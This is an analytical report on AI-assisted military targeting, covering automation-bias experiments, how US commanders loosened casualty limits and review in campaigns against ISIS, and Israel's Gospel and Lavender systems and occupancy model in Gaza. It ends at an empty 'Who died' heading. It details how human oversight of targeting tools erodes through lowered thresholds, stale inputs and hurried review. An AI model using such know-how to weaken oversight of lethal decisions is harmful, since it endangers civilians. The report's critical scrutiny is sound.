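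Advice in the experiment was also wrong far more often than any military would tolerate. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the West Point researchers cite, found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who carefully checks 20 recommendations from a tool that is right 95 percent of the time will find one mistake on average, and quite possibly none. After a month of this, checking the next recommendation properly takes some discipline. The experiment could not reproduce that experience because it had only ten rounds, which took a median of 12 minutes.

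The cadets also had no stake in the result. They earned course credit for finishing the survey, whatever they answered, and no superior wanted a particular answer. At Hawija, an officer who doubted the estimate would have had to hold up a strike that the general had already approved. It is unknown how many of the cadets who resisted a wrong algorithm would also have resisted a general.

Finally, the experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could revise their answers. This gap is serious for civilian protection because failure to detect civilians accounted for most of the casualties at the bombed sites that Khan's team visited. If a tool fails to flag people in a house, even a sceptical officer has no wrong recommendation to reject.

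### Orders, speed and workload

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin do not claim that their results show AI targeting is safe. They point out that standard procedures might require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, which they would blame on senior decisions rather than an individual operator's bias. The two problems need different remedies. Training can teach an operator to doubt a recommendation, but it does little good if the written procedure requires the operator to accept it.

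The Army taught Patriot operators to trust the missile system too much, although people usually cite the case as an example of automation bias. Their training rewarded quick reactions, and their guidance made automatic engagement the default. Commanders can also change a tool's settings deliberately, and officers who then follow its output are obeying a policy.

Dorsey and Bo doubt that militaries can rely on human review, even when there are no such orders. They argue that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can combine to distort oversight. Press reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza made this worry more concrete. On this view, a headquarters can make officers defer to the tool without ordering them to, by setting a pace at which they can do nothing else.

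Shereshevsky illustrates the change in volume with a traditional process that might identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. If one officer reviews them all, the time available for each target falls from more than two working days to 12 minutes, assuming a ten-hour shift with no breaks. The officer may be just as sceptical as before but has no time to request new imagery, call someone who knows the neighbourhood or consult a lawyer.

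The number of mistaken approvals depends on three quantities:

**Mistaken approvals = nominations × share that are wrong × share of wrong nominations that reviewers miss**

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 nominations, 10 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors. Ten mistaken strikes get through. With 10,000 nominations and equally careful reviewers, 100 get through. If the extra work means that reviewers catch only half of the errors, 500 get through. The West Point experiment bears on the share of errors that reviewers miss, and only for people with a light workload. Dorsey and Bo worry that more nominations raise that share.

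Military writers have described how officers could come to defer to a tool. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes "accept-and-forget" thinking, in which leaders treat a rapid answer as already vetted and move on. A 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that overloaded decision-makers will bundle decisions together to clear a backlog. An officer might then approve 30 targets at once, after a discussion of only the few that looked difficult. Both pieces are commentary, and neither shows how often this happens.

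In ordinary automation bias, as War on the Rocks (2026) explains, a commander can see several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. A system that sorts and filters information for speed can also narrow the choice before the commander knows there was one. If the software leaves out the option of striking at night, or the report that a family has returned, even a very sceptical commander may approve the strike. Experiments that count how often people change their answers will not detect this, because nobody is overruling anything.

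Neither side has tested the conditions the other cares about. Dorsey and Bo's argument about workload is plausible, and the arithmetic supports it, but they have not shown how quickly review deteriorates as the number of targets grows. The West Point and Israeli experiments are evidence that military users do not simply believe a machine, but they tested individuals, not a staff with a quota. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin propose laboratory experiments with teams. A useful experiment would give one team ten files and another two hundred, with the same proportion of planted errors, and have a superior ask both teams every hour how many targets were ready.

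## How do commanders and users loosen a tool's limits?

An officer can check every recommendation carefully and still approve more harmful strikes than before if somebody has relaxed the limit the officer checks against. Relaxing the limit usually requires no change to the software. Official documents, officers' recollections and press investigations describe eight ways of doing it in American campaigns since 2001.

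| What changes | Who can change it | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The casualty cut-off goes up | The president, the defense secretary or, if they have set none, the regional commander | A dated order or rules of engagement, usually secret |
| Superiors approve exceptions as routine | The authority above the commander who asks | A request and an answer, sometimes only a phone call |
| A lower confidence in identification is enough | Leaders who write the policy, or whoever controls the tool's settings | A policy text or a changed setting |
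| The target gets a higher rating | Intelligence staff and commanders | A rating in the target file, with no unit to check it against |
| The estimate uses favourable or old inputs | Analysts, and commanders who postpone a strike | Dates and assumptions in the file |
| Fewer people count as civilians | Policy-makers before a strike, assessors after it | Very little, because the dead appear in the records as fighters |
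| The strike goes into a category with lighter review | The team that requests it and the officer who approves it | A label such as "self-defence" in the strike log |
| Staff get less time for review | Commanders who set the pace | Times in chat logs and the length of the video |

### A higher number, or an exception to it

Under the 2015 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, the president or the defense secretary set the cut-off for an operation, and a regional commander could set one if they had not. Raising the cut-off therefore required new rules or orders, even if the public never saw them.

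In the war against ISIS, the limit on civilian casualties came to vary by area, according to six unnamed defence officials who spoke to Military Times (2016). The limit for striking a machine-gun post in the desert was still zero, but several areas now had limits of up to ten. Commanders had previously accepted civilian casualties only in very limited cases. An area could be as small as a city block, and the higher limit could last a few hours. A retired officer recalled limits of up to 26 in Iraq during the troop surge that began in 2007, so ten was not unusually high by earlier standards.

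Lower-level commanders also gained the power to approve riskier strikes. From autumn 2015, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who led the campaign, took over many of these decisions from CENTCOM, and Military Times reported that lower-ranking officers made some of them. The coalition's spokesman, Colonel Steve Warren, said the change "does not translate to more civilian casualties". The New Arab's *US relax rules on bombing IS in civilian areas* reported that commanders who had to make repeated requests about similar targets, such as oil trucks, could miss the chance to hit an important one.

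Warren may have been right about the delegation itself, which changes who decides but not how many deaths are acceptable. In the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022), Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force special operations controller, points out that a 2018 Pentagon review concluded that delegation "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". But the limits rose in the same months, so the two effects would be hard to separate. The Pentagon also acknowledges a drawback to delegation. Its law of war manual, quoted in The Cipher Brief, says that senior commanders are likely to understand the wider context better and to have more resources for precautions.

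Peter Gersten, the retired Air Force officer who recalled how the cut-off began, has also described how exceptions to it worked in 2015 and 2016. When a strike looked likely to exceed the cut-off, he called MacFarland, who eventually told him to ask CENTCOM directly instead. Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then CENTCOM's commander, at night to request a value of 15. He told Defense Daily that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best.

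Gersten took this as Austin telling him to make his own judgement of proportionality, as the law requires of a commander, and not as a loophole. He thought the number had only ever been an aid to that judgement. He has a good point about the law, since Austin had the authority to approve these strikes. The unbroken record of approvals is also less damning than it sounds, because an experienced officer who woke his superior only for strong cases would expect approval nearly every time.

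But the cut-off was supposed to produce a second opinion. If Austin handed the decision back to Gersten, nobody more senior weighed the expected deaths, and Gersten in effect set the limit himself. It would help to know how many requests he made and whether Austin ever asked for a smaller bomb or a later hour. Gersten was speaking only from memory, and he added that discussions took hours when there was time for them. A targeting tool that flags every strike above the limit would have the same weakness, because staff will learn to treat the flags as a formality if each one ends in approval.

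A commander can also keep the limits unchanged and rate the target as more valuable. The campaign against ISIS permitted more civilian harm for more valuable targets, so raising a target's rating had the same effect as raising the limit. In 2014 commanders treated seven ISIS headquarters in Raqqa as off limits because they were too close to civilians. By 2016 the strategy had shifted to the group's finances, and commanders were weighing the value of banks and oil sites against the risk to civilians who worked at or visited them. The shift may well have been justified, since the money paid for fighters.

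Outsiders can't easily tell an honest threat rating from a dishonest one. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security officials who said the Trump administration had inflated threat assessments, broadened target categories and lowered the level of approval required for lethal force. A written order could confirm or refute the last two claims. Inflated assessments are harder to prove because a file that calls a man a senior leader looks the same whether an analyst found new evidence or a superior wanted a higher rating.

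### Weaker evidence and older facts

In 2017 the Trump administration loosened the rules for US strikes outside conventional war zones, lowering the required confidence that the intended target was present from "near certainty" to "reasonable certainty", according to Human Rights Watch (2017). On paper, it still required near certainty that no civilians would die. But the secret rules allowed "variations", and officials who reviewed them in 2021 found that the principles for certain countries often kept near certainty for women and children while accepting reasonable certainty for adult men, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Gulf News.

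Thomas Bossert, who helped develop the 2017 rules as a White House adviser, said they reflected American values and the law of war, and that nobody should replace them without examining their results. The rules became public only after the Times and the American Civil Liberties Union sued for them.

To apply these policies in software, someone has to turn a phrase into a number. Suppose a tool's confidence scores are accurate. If it nominates only people with a score of at least 95 percent, no more than one nomination in 20 should be wrong. If someone lowers the minimum to 80 percent, up to one in five could be. That person need not be a general or a lawyer, and the only record of the change might be a line in a settings log, if the developers built one.

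Old information has a similar effect, because it lets a strike pass on facts that may no longer hold. Khan's New York Times investigation, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes attacks on four ISIS targets in Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017 that killed at least ten civilians. The intelligence on two of the targets, both supposed headquarters, came from single reports that were months old. Commanders had postponed the attacks until allied Syrian forces were pushing into the town. The file on the first headquarters listed the evidence that only ISIS used it as "insufficient", but it had already come off the restricted list. Staff had one minute of video of that building and less than two minutes of the other, both in densely populated areas.

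The delay had a sensible military purpose. But collateral damage estimates are "perishable", according to the Joint Chiefs' instruction, so the delay also made a fresh check more important, and a minute of video could hardly provide one.

The instruction also requires commands to record the date, time and reason for each change to the no-strike list, so a school's removal from the list should be clearly documented. But if a building shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, commands should work to remove its civilian entry from the database, leaving only the military target. Intelligence analysts keep the removed entry under review, though a planner who opens the target's record may not learn that the building used to be a school.

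Favourable assumptions are harder to spot than old dates. The Hawija strike needed an estimate of zero civilian casualties, partly because the Dutch air force flew only missions with that estimate, and the staff reworked the plan until they got it. This is the clearest documented case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for a particular result. Khan found that secondary explosions, which the estimation method leaves out, accounted for nearly a third of all the civilian casualties that the military acknowledged in Iraq and Syria.

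### A strike with lighter review

As the war against ISIS went on, strikes that staff had vetted for weeks became rarer, and commanders removed some approval steps for quicker strikes. After a December 2016 directive, some American advisers on the ground no longer needed to get approval through a command centre in Baghdad, according to Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed*.

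Strikes justified as self-defence could skip most of the remaining steps. Talon Anvil, a secret strike cell of about 20 people, mainly soldiers from the Army's Delta Force, chose targets in the air war in Syria. In December 2021 the New York Times reported that the cell had repeatedly sidestepped the rules meant to protect civilians. Dave Philipps, one of the reporters, explained how it did so in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*.

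Normally the cell had to observe a target for a certain time, and a commander, sometimes with a lawyer beside them, had to approve the strike. The cell could skip these steps if an enemy was about to kill American or allied troops. According to Philipps, the cell thought commanders said "no" or "wait" too often, so it began to describe the vast majority of its strikes as self-defence. These included attacks on people far behind the front line who had only a tenuous connection to ISIS supplies. He estimates that the cell launched 80 or 90 percent of the strikes, but he had no exact figure because its work was so secret.

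Before dawn one morning in March 2017, a drone was circling over Karama, a farming village that allied forces would reach a week later. The cell told the drone's crew and analysts that it wanted to "go Winchester", which means using up every weapon on board. It had intelligence that one building was an ISIS command centre. The crew saw no movement and picked up no enemy radios or phones, and the team's instinct was to watch for a couple of hours, but the cell ordered a 500-pound bomb at once. Women and children stumbled out of the smoke, and the team counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured. The team reported the casualties immediately, but when the Times later gave CENTCOM the date and place, CENTCOM replied that the strike had never happened.

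Philipps heard of pilots who refused to drop bombs and analysts who argued with the cell over a secure phone. The cell's members rotated out after about three months, and people who worked with them noticed clusters of bad strikes when a new team arrived. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, used "normalisation of deviance" to describe how an organisation comes to accept a departure from its rules after nothing bad seems to follow. The term fits Talon Anvil quite well, because the cell saw territory fall every week, and an incident like Karama brought no public report or discipline that might have led the next team to stop.

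Bryant rejects this account of the cell. Under the standing US rules, self-defence covers allies as well as Americans, and applies to imminent attacks as well as those in progress. His example is gun trucks driving towards friendly forces from miles away, and he argues that no fixed distance from the front makes such a target unlawful. He also maintains that a senior officer approved every strike or had delegated the authority to approve it. These are good reasons not to count every distant strike as an abuse, but establishing how many of the cell's strikes resembled the gun trucks would require the strike files.

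Bryant's article also explains why the self-defence label was attractive. Commanders can declare an enemy force hostile, after which its members are lawful targets even if they are not attacking anyone. If commanders had declared ISIS hostile, they could have carried out a planned strike on its fighters without claiming self-defence, but approval could have taken hours, days or weeks.

The Pentagon's most detailed response concerns a different strike, at Baghuz in Syria on 18 March 2019. Austin, by then defense secretary, appointed General Michael Garrett to examine it, and Garrett's committee reviewed 124 documents and 29 hours of video. The U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) concludes that ISIS had launched a counterattack, that allied forces had asked for help, and that the strikes were lawful and proportionate. The American commander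 had repeatedly received confirmation that there were no civilians in the area, but the data behind it turned out to be partly wrong. Garrett found serious delays in reporting the deaths but no evidence that anyone tried to hide them.

The counterattack makes the claim of self-defence at Baghuz much more convincing than the same claim about a quiet village would be. Human Rights Watch (2022) objected that the reviewers seemed to have relied on the same incomplete information as the people who ordered the strike. A larger limitation is that Garrett assessed the Times's allegations only as they related to that day, so his findings do not establish whether Talon Anvil routinely misused the self-defence rule in the years before.

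The Baghuz figures also illustrate how classification can reduce the civilian count. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action* gives the Pentagon's breakdown of 52 enemies killed, 51 of them adult men, and four civilians killed, a woman and three children. Another 15 civilians were wounded, all women or children, so the Pentagon counted no men among the civilian casualties. CIVIC, which campaigns for the protection of civilians in war, criticised the Pentagon for repeatedly failing to presume that people are civilians when their status is in doubt.

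Most of the men at Baghuz may have been fighters, since it was among the last places ISIS held, but a count with no male civilians looks more like the result of a general assumption than of 51 separate findings. A source told The Intercept that the military made a similar assumption in Afghanistan, where it often treated closeness to a target as evidence about who had died. Assuming that men are fighters would also lower an estimate made before a strike. If a compound holds ten men and two children, and the staff count every man as a fighter, the estimate of civilian deaths cannot exceed two.

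Officials can also leave a whole category of strikes out of the count of civilian deaths. The Pentagon reported 153 civilian deaths from its operations in 2025, but that figure excludes everyone who died in its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026).

### The same tool with a higher cut-off

Changing a tool's limit can change which strikes go ahead, even when the software stays the same. Suppose a tool estimates the deaths from every strike that planners propose, and commanders carry out all strikes with estimates at or below the limit and drop the rest.

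| | Cut-off of 1 | Cut-off of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that pass | 200 | 600 |
| Average expected deaths per strike | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total expected deaths | 100 | 1,200 |
| Actual deaths if the tool shows half the true figure | 200 | 2,400 |

Raising the cut-off from one to five triples the number of strikes and multiplies the expected deaths by twelve. The 400 additional strikes account for 1,100 of those deaths, an average of 2.75 each, because these are the strikes the old cut-off would have stopped. Tests of the tool before and after the change would show the same accuracy.

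The higher limit also makes the tool's errors more harmful. If it underestimates the deaths from every strike by half, it misses 100 deaths under the strict limit and 1,200 under the loose one. A military that has tested a tool under strict limits therefore can't assume that the same error rate will be tolerable after it relaxes them.

Staff could keep the official limit of one expected death and still get the same 600 strikes by entering a fifth of the true population density in each estimate. A strike with five expected deaths would then be recorded as having one. Before rounding, the campaign's files would show a total of 240 expected deaths instead of 1,200, and a senior officer who read them would think the limit was working well.

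More precise weapons can have a milder version of this effect. If a new missile halves the danger of each strike, commanders can keep the number of strikes constant and kill fewer civilians, or they can approve strikes that used to be too dangerous. Larry Lewis, the analyst who worked on the 2018 review, told Khan that the American military had used its technology for "attacks that maybe we couldn't do before". He also found that the proportion of civilian casualties rose every year that Talon Anvil operated in Syria, until it was about ten times the rate for similar operations in Afghanistan. Differences between the two wars may explain some of that gap, but it still suggests that precision alone does not protect civilians.

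### Open decisions and hidden ones

Much of this loosening is open, at least within the government, and can be lawful. A president may raise a cut-off or let field commanders approve strikes, as long as each attack still meets the rules on proportionality and precautions. Early in 2025 the Trump administration eased the limits on strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields, a change that CBS News reported and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed. An official told Air Force Times (2025) that military leaders thought the previous administration had been too involved in approving strikes, which slowed the response to fleeting targets. The War Zone reports that defence officials later credited the new authority for a rapid attack on a ship carrying weapons to the Somali jihadist group al-Shabaab. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the change also expanded the pool of people whom commanders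 could target.

Limits that are too strict can also lead to deaths. Bryant's case is strongest for troops under fire, who may die while headquarters completes a full review. His argument about planned operations is more moderate. After joining the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, he told The Spokesman-Review that some strikes had been "caught at chokepoints", and that senior military commanders could approve many of them without asking Washington. Bryant evidently favours both faster approval and better protection of civilians.

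In the invented example, the 400 extra strikes would have to save more than 2.75 civilians each, on average, to make up for the civilians they killed. If the tool's estimates are half the true number, that figure rises to 5.5. A strike that stopped a car bomb on its way to a market could easily save that many, while a strike on an empty checkpoint would not. The law doesn't require this calculation, but anyone who defends a higher cut-off as the humane choice needs to do some version of it.

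Hidden loosening makes the sum impossible to calculate. A commander who raises the limit to five leaves an order that a successor can examine and reverse. But if an analyst enters too few residents, or a strike cell labels a planned attack as self-defence, the old limit still seems to apply in the file. Neither needs to intend any deception, since the analyst may trust an outdated population density table and the strike cell may sincerely see every truck as a threat.

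Officials make some changes formally but describe them in a way that obscures their effect. After the December 2016 directive, a coalition spokesman confirmed that commanders had adjusted the rules of engagement in Iraq. In March 2017, twelve days after the Mosul strike that killed 105 civilians, General Joseph Votel of CENTCOM told Congress, "We have not relaxed the rules of engagement". In the same testimony, according to The Washington Times (2017), he acknowledged that senior commanders could now delegate control of air power "down to the tactical edge". Both statements may have been accurate if the standard for a lawful strike was the same and only the approving officer had changed. Members of Congress who heard only the first would not have learned about the delegation.

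In 2021 the Biden administration tried to decide whether the near-certainty standard should again protect adult men as fully as women and children. Officials wanted to compare civilian casualties from strikes under the Obama and Trump rules. They expected the review to take about 60 days but were soon talking about six months, partly because they disagreed about whether the military's casualty figures were accurate.

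## What is known about Israel's use of AI targeting tools in Gaza?

In October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel, killing up to 1,200 people and taking roughly 250 hostages. Israel began its war in Gaza that day with software that could propose targets far faster than its analysts could. Its commanders also raised the number of civilians that an officer could put at risk in a single strike that day. Reporters have since learned a good deal about the software and the rules, but it is much harder to say how many deaths each explains, because most of the evidence comes from anonymous soldiers and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes important parts of it.

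A few news organisations did most of the reporting. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence for *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) and six intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’* (2024). The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) used the same six testimonies, so it doesn't confirm them independently. In December 2024 The Washington Post published an investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The same month, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reported the findings of a New York Times team that had interviewed over 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets.

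### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other sites to attack. According to the Post, its algorithms search a store of intelligence that soldiers call "the pool", which includes intercepted messages, satellite images and social media data. The algorithms then produce coordinates for suspected tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, the military's list of places and people to strike. One image-recognition program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging around buried rockets. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

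The IDF has promoted Gospel publicly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. On 2 November 2023 the IDF announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. That figure appears to be the total for the whole campaign up to that date, so it probably isn't a useful measure of the software's contribution. By 10 November the IDF counted 15,000 targets in all, or about 430 a day, and at that pace it would have hit roughly 11,600 by 2 November.

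According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an allied group. Three people described a similar score to The Washington Post. A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phones or addresses, or appeared in Hamas files.

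Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers supply data on people they regard as militants and on a much larger population whose status is unconfirmed. The program finds features common to the first group and ranks everyone else by how closely they resemble it. The training data include no confirmed civilians, so a police officer or a militant's brother can score highly because he talks to the same people as militants do. Israeli officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target.

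The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The description of Lavender may be partly right, since the soldiers who spoke to Kingsley also called it a database, with the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. A database can store scores that another program produces. But the denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the presentation in which the officer described one that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021.

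A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracked the phones of people on the target list and alerted an officer when one of them came home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but confirmed no other technical details.

Before the war, analysts needed at least two independent sources for each target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Even then, the reports that reached senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. Two of The Washington Post's sources said an audit had found one language program less accurate than a human officer, but without that information, a commander who distrusted the software could not have singled out its recommendations for a closer look.

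### From five civilians to twenty

The Times team's chronology is the best available because the team reviewed military orders and checked them with officers who knew their content. Israeli rules had four levels of risk, allowing zero, five, ten or twenty civilian deaths per strike.

| Date | Rule reported by Kingsley |
|---|---|
| Earlier Gaza wars | Many strikes only if officers expected no civilian harm; sometimes up to 5 deaths, rarely 10 or more |
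| 7 October 2023, 13:00 | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October, 22:50 | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| Two days later | No daily limit |
| 5 November | Special permission needed to endanger more than 10 civilians when striking low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
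| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed for nearly all strikes of that size, except against the most senior Hamas commanders |

The short-lived daily limit of 500 endangered civilians would have been a meaningful constraint. Israel bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 540 a day, so the limit would have allowed an average of less than one endangered civilian per target. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers might have read the limit as a quota. That is a fair concern about the order's wording, but without the limit, the rules did not cap the total number of civilians endangered by strikes that were each permitted individually.

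In April 2024, two of +972 Magazine's sources had already described limits of 15 and 20 civilians for junior operatives. The officer it calls B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then five, and then higher again. Fifteen is not one of the four levels in the Times account, so B. may have misremembered, or his unit may have had its own instruction. According to both investigations, though, officers could accept many civilian deaths to kill a fighter of little importance.

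The army allowed far more civilian deaths in strikes on senior commanders. +972 Magazine's sources said it had several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians to kill one battalion or brigade commander. One source said it authorised about 300 civilian deaths for the strike on Ayman Nofal in October 2023. Four officers told the Times that generals or political leaders occasionally approved strikes endangering more than 100 people. Three of them gave the attack on Ibrahim Biari as an example. Airwars estimated that at least 125 other people died in that attack.

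It is less certain how far these rules departed from earlier practice, because two sources who both describe a large increase in permitted civilian deaths give very different earlier limits. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told the Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. A source in +972 Magazine's first investigation recalled that the military had permitted dozens of civilian deaths for a senior official in previous operations.

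The IDF acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October, but maintained that its methods remained lawful. It argued that Hamas's attack, tunnels and practice of hiding among civilians had made the war unlike any other. The IDF had earlier told the Guardian that commanders assess the expected advantage and harm for each target rather than "categorically". An order allowing up to 20 civilian deaths does not disprove this, because a casualty limit mainly determines who can approve a strike. But +972 Magazine's sources said that nobody made this assessment for individual junior militants. If they are right, the limit had replaced the legal judgement. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that a military cannot set one tolerable number for a whole category of targets.

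### Counting people who have moved

A limit of 20 protects people only if officers know roughly how many are in the building. According to 17 soldiers and officials who spoke to the Times, intelligence officers routinely used a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. This gave an estimate of the share of residents who had stayed. Officers then assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate:

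**Estimated occupants = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents still there**

If half of a sector's residents had left, the military counted a house that used to hold ten people as holding five. +972 Magazine's sources described the same calculation and said that, to save time, nobody watched the houses to check the result. Just Security notes that the military then used this rough figure to judge whether the expected harm was excessive.

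The model's estimate can be accurate for a neighbourhood but badly wrong for a single house. Suppose ten houses have ten residents each, and eighty people flee while the other twenty gather in two of the houses. The phone data correctly show that 20 percent have stayed, so the model assigns two people to each house. Its total of twenty is correct, but eight houses are empty and the other two hold ten people each. If officers strike when tracking software reports that a target is at home, they will choose only from the occupied houses, and each estimate will be a fifth of the true number.

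On 16 November 2023 Israel struck a house in Zeitoun, a largely depopulated part of Gaza City. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were inside when the bomb hit and that at least 42 died. If a tenth of the neighbourhood had stayed, the model would have estimated 1.6 occupants. Even if nobody had left, it would have estimated only 16, because it could not add relatives who moved in. The IDF said it had been aiming at a tunnel. The Times does not have the actual estimate for the strike, so the case shows a flaw in the model but not necessarily how many people the officers believed were inside.

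Phone data could also mislead, because Israel had cut Gaza's electricity and people with dead phones looked like people who had left. Reception failed across Gaza several hours before the Zeitoun strike, so even a careful attempt to trace the residents' phones might have found nobody. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be related data in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website. For each of the 620 blocks, the file listed population movements, past attacks and population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the file for.

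The estimates also went out of date quickly. Eight officers described gaps of hours between the assessment and the strike. In one attack on a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, officers had last checked his location seven hours earlier. He was no longer there, and the strike killed two women.

Some units did much better at checking who would be harmed. Officers sometimes hacked a target's phone to hear who was with him, or traced the phones of a building's known residents, which could take more than an hour. Two of the Post's sources described software that combined phone signals with image recognition on drone footage. But seven officials and soldiers told the Times that officers often lacked the time for sophisticated surveillance, particularly when the target was a low-ranking militant.

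American special operations officers began warning their Israeli counterparts about the model in November 2023, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drones to look for civilians. According to internal assessments, little changed for at least several weeks. The military also could not learn from the results. Eleven officers said that it rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, and +972 Magazine's sources said that it had dropped the usual post-strike check for junior targets. The IDF did not answer the Times's questions about the model. It had told the Guardian that it used "a variety of assessment methods" to get the most accurate estimate possible in the circumstances.

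### Twenty seconds or five hours

In the best-known claim about Lavender, B. told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day and checked only that the voice on the phone was male. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups had no female fighters. This check could catch cases where a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not to his brother or son. B. said such handovers caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

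In a footnote to their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of approvals in seconds "likely incorrect". Citing the Post, they attribute the outcomes to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, in other words to Israel's rules of engagement. The Post supports them only in part. It reports that vetting took from three minutes to five hours, but that range covers recommendations from both Gospel and Lavender, and the Post does not report how many took close to three minutes. Its sources also said that the army reduced the required human-derived intelligence for a Lavender target from two pieces to one, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked without corroboration. At certain times, according to these sources, the only check was that the target was male, which takes seconds to confirm.

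The Times found that practice varied by unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, an entry in Lavender was enough. The IDF denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. These accounts could all be true, since practice may also have changed from week to week.

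Kahn and colleagues' view of the role of command is better supported. B. said he was following a protocol. The army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after analysts checked several hundred names and judged 90 percent of them correct. From then on, according to the sources, officers were essentially told to treat a name on the list as an order. Automation bias may also have played a part, since B. preferred a "statistical mechanism" to a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But even a sceptical officer would have had little room to act on his doubts.

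Commanders also controlled the list's length. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his team for more. When the definition of a Hamas operative was broadened, the machine began to list police officers and civil defence workers. One source said the developers had also included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry in the training data. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), which treats the +972 account as a disputed illustration, separates the stages of deciding which kinds of people are lawful targets, classifying individuals, and then locating them. A mistake at the first stage can put a police officer on the list, and a mistake at the last can lead to a militant's brother being targeted because he is carrying the militant's phone. Spending longer checking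 the classification might not catch either mistake.

The 90 percent figure is suspect for the same reason. It measured affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than being a fighter, and it applied to the threshold in use when the analysts drew their sample. At its peak the list reportedly held 37,000 names, though the IDF denies that a kill list existed. If 90 percent were correct, that would be 33,300 militants, while pre-war estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000. Islamic Jihad's fighters could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had found nearly everyone in both groups. It seems more likely that accuracy was lower at the peak, or that "affiliation" included many people who did not fight.

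To separate hurried review from a low threshold, investigators would need more than the number of mistaken strikes. Suppose Lavender nominates 1,000 people.

| | Nominations that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Mistaken approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, careful review | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Strict threshold, hurried review | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| Low threshold, careful review | 400 | 80% | 80 |

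The last two rows show the same number of mistakes, but for different reasons. To tell them apart, investigators would need a dated history of the threshold, logs of when each officer opened and approved a file, and the share of nominations that reviewers rejected. If the threshold stayed the same and reviewers rejected a smaller share of nominations as review times shortened, hurried review was probably to blame. If reviewers worked as carefully as before but the list contained more wrong names after each threshold change, the threshold was probably the cause. Investigators would also need the written orders on corroboration to establish whether commanders had approved 20-second checks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems.

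### Who died

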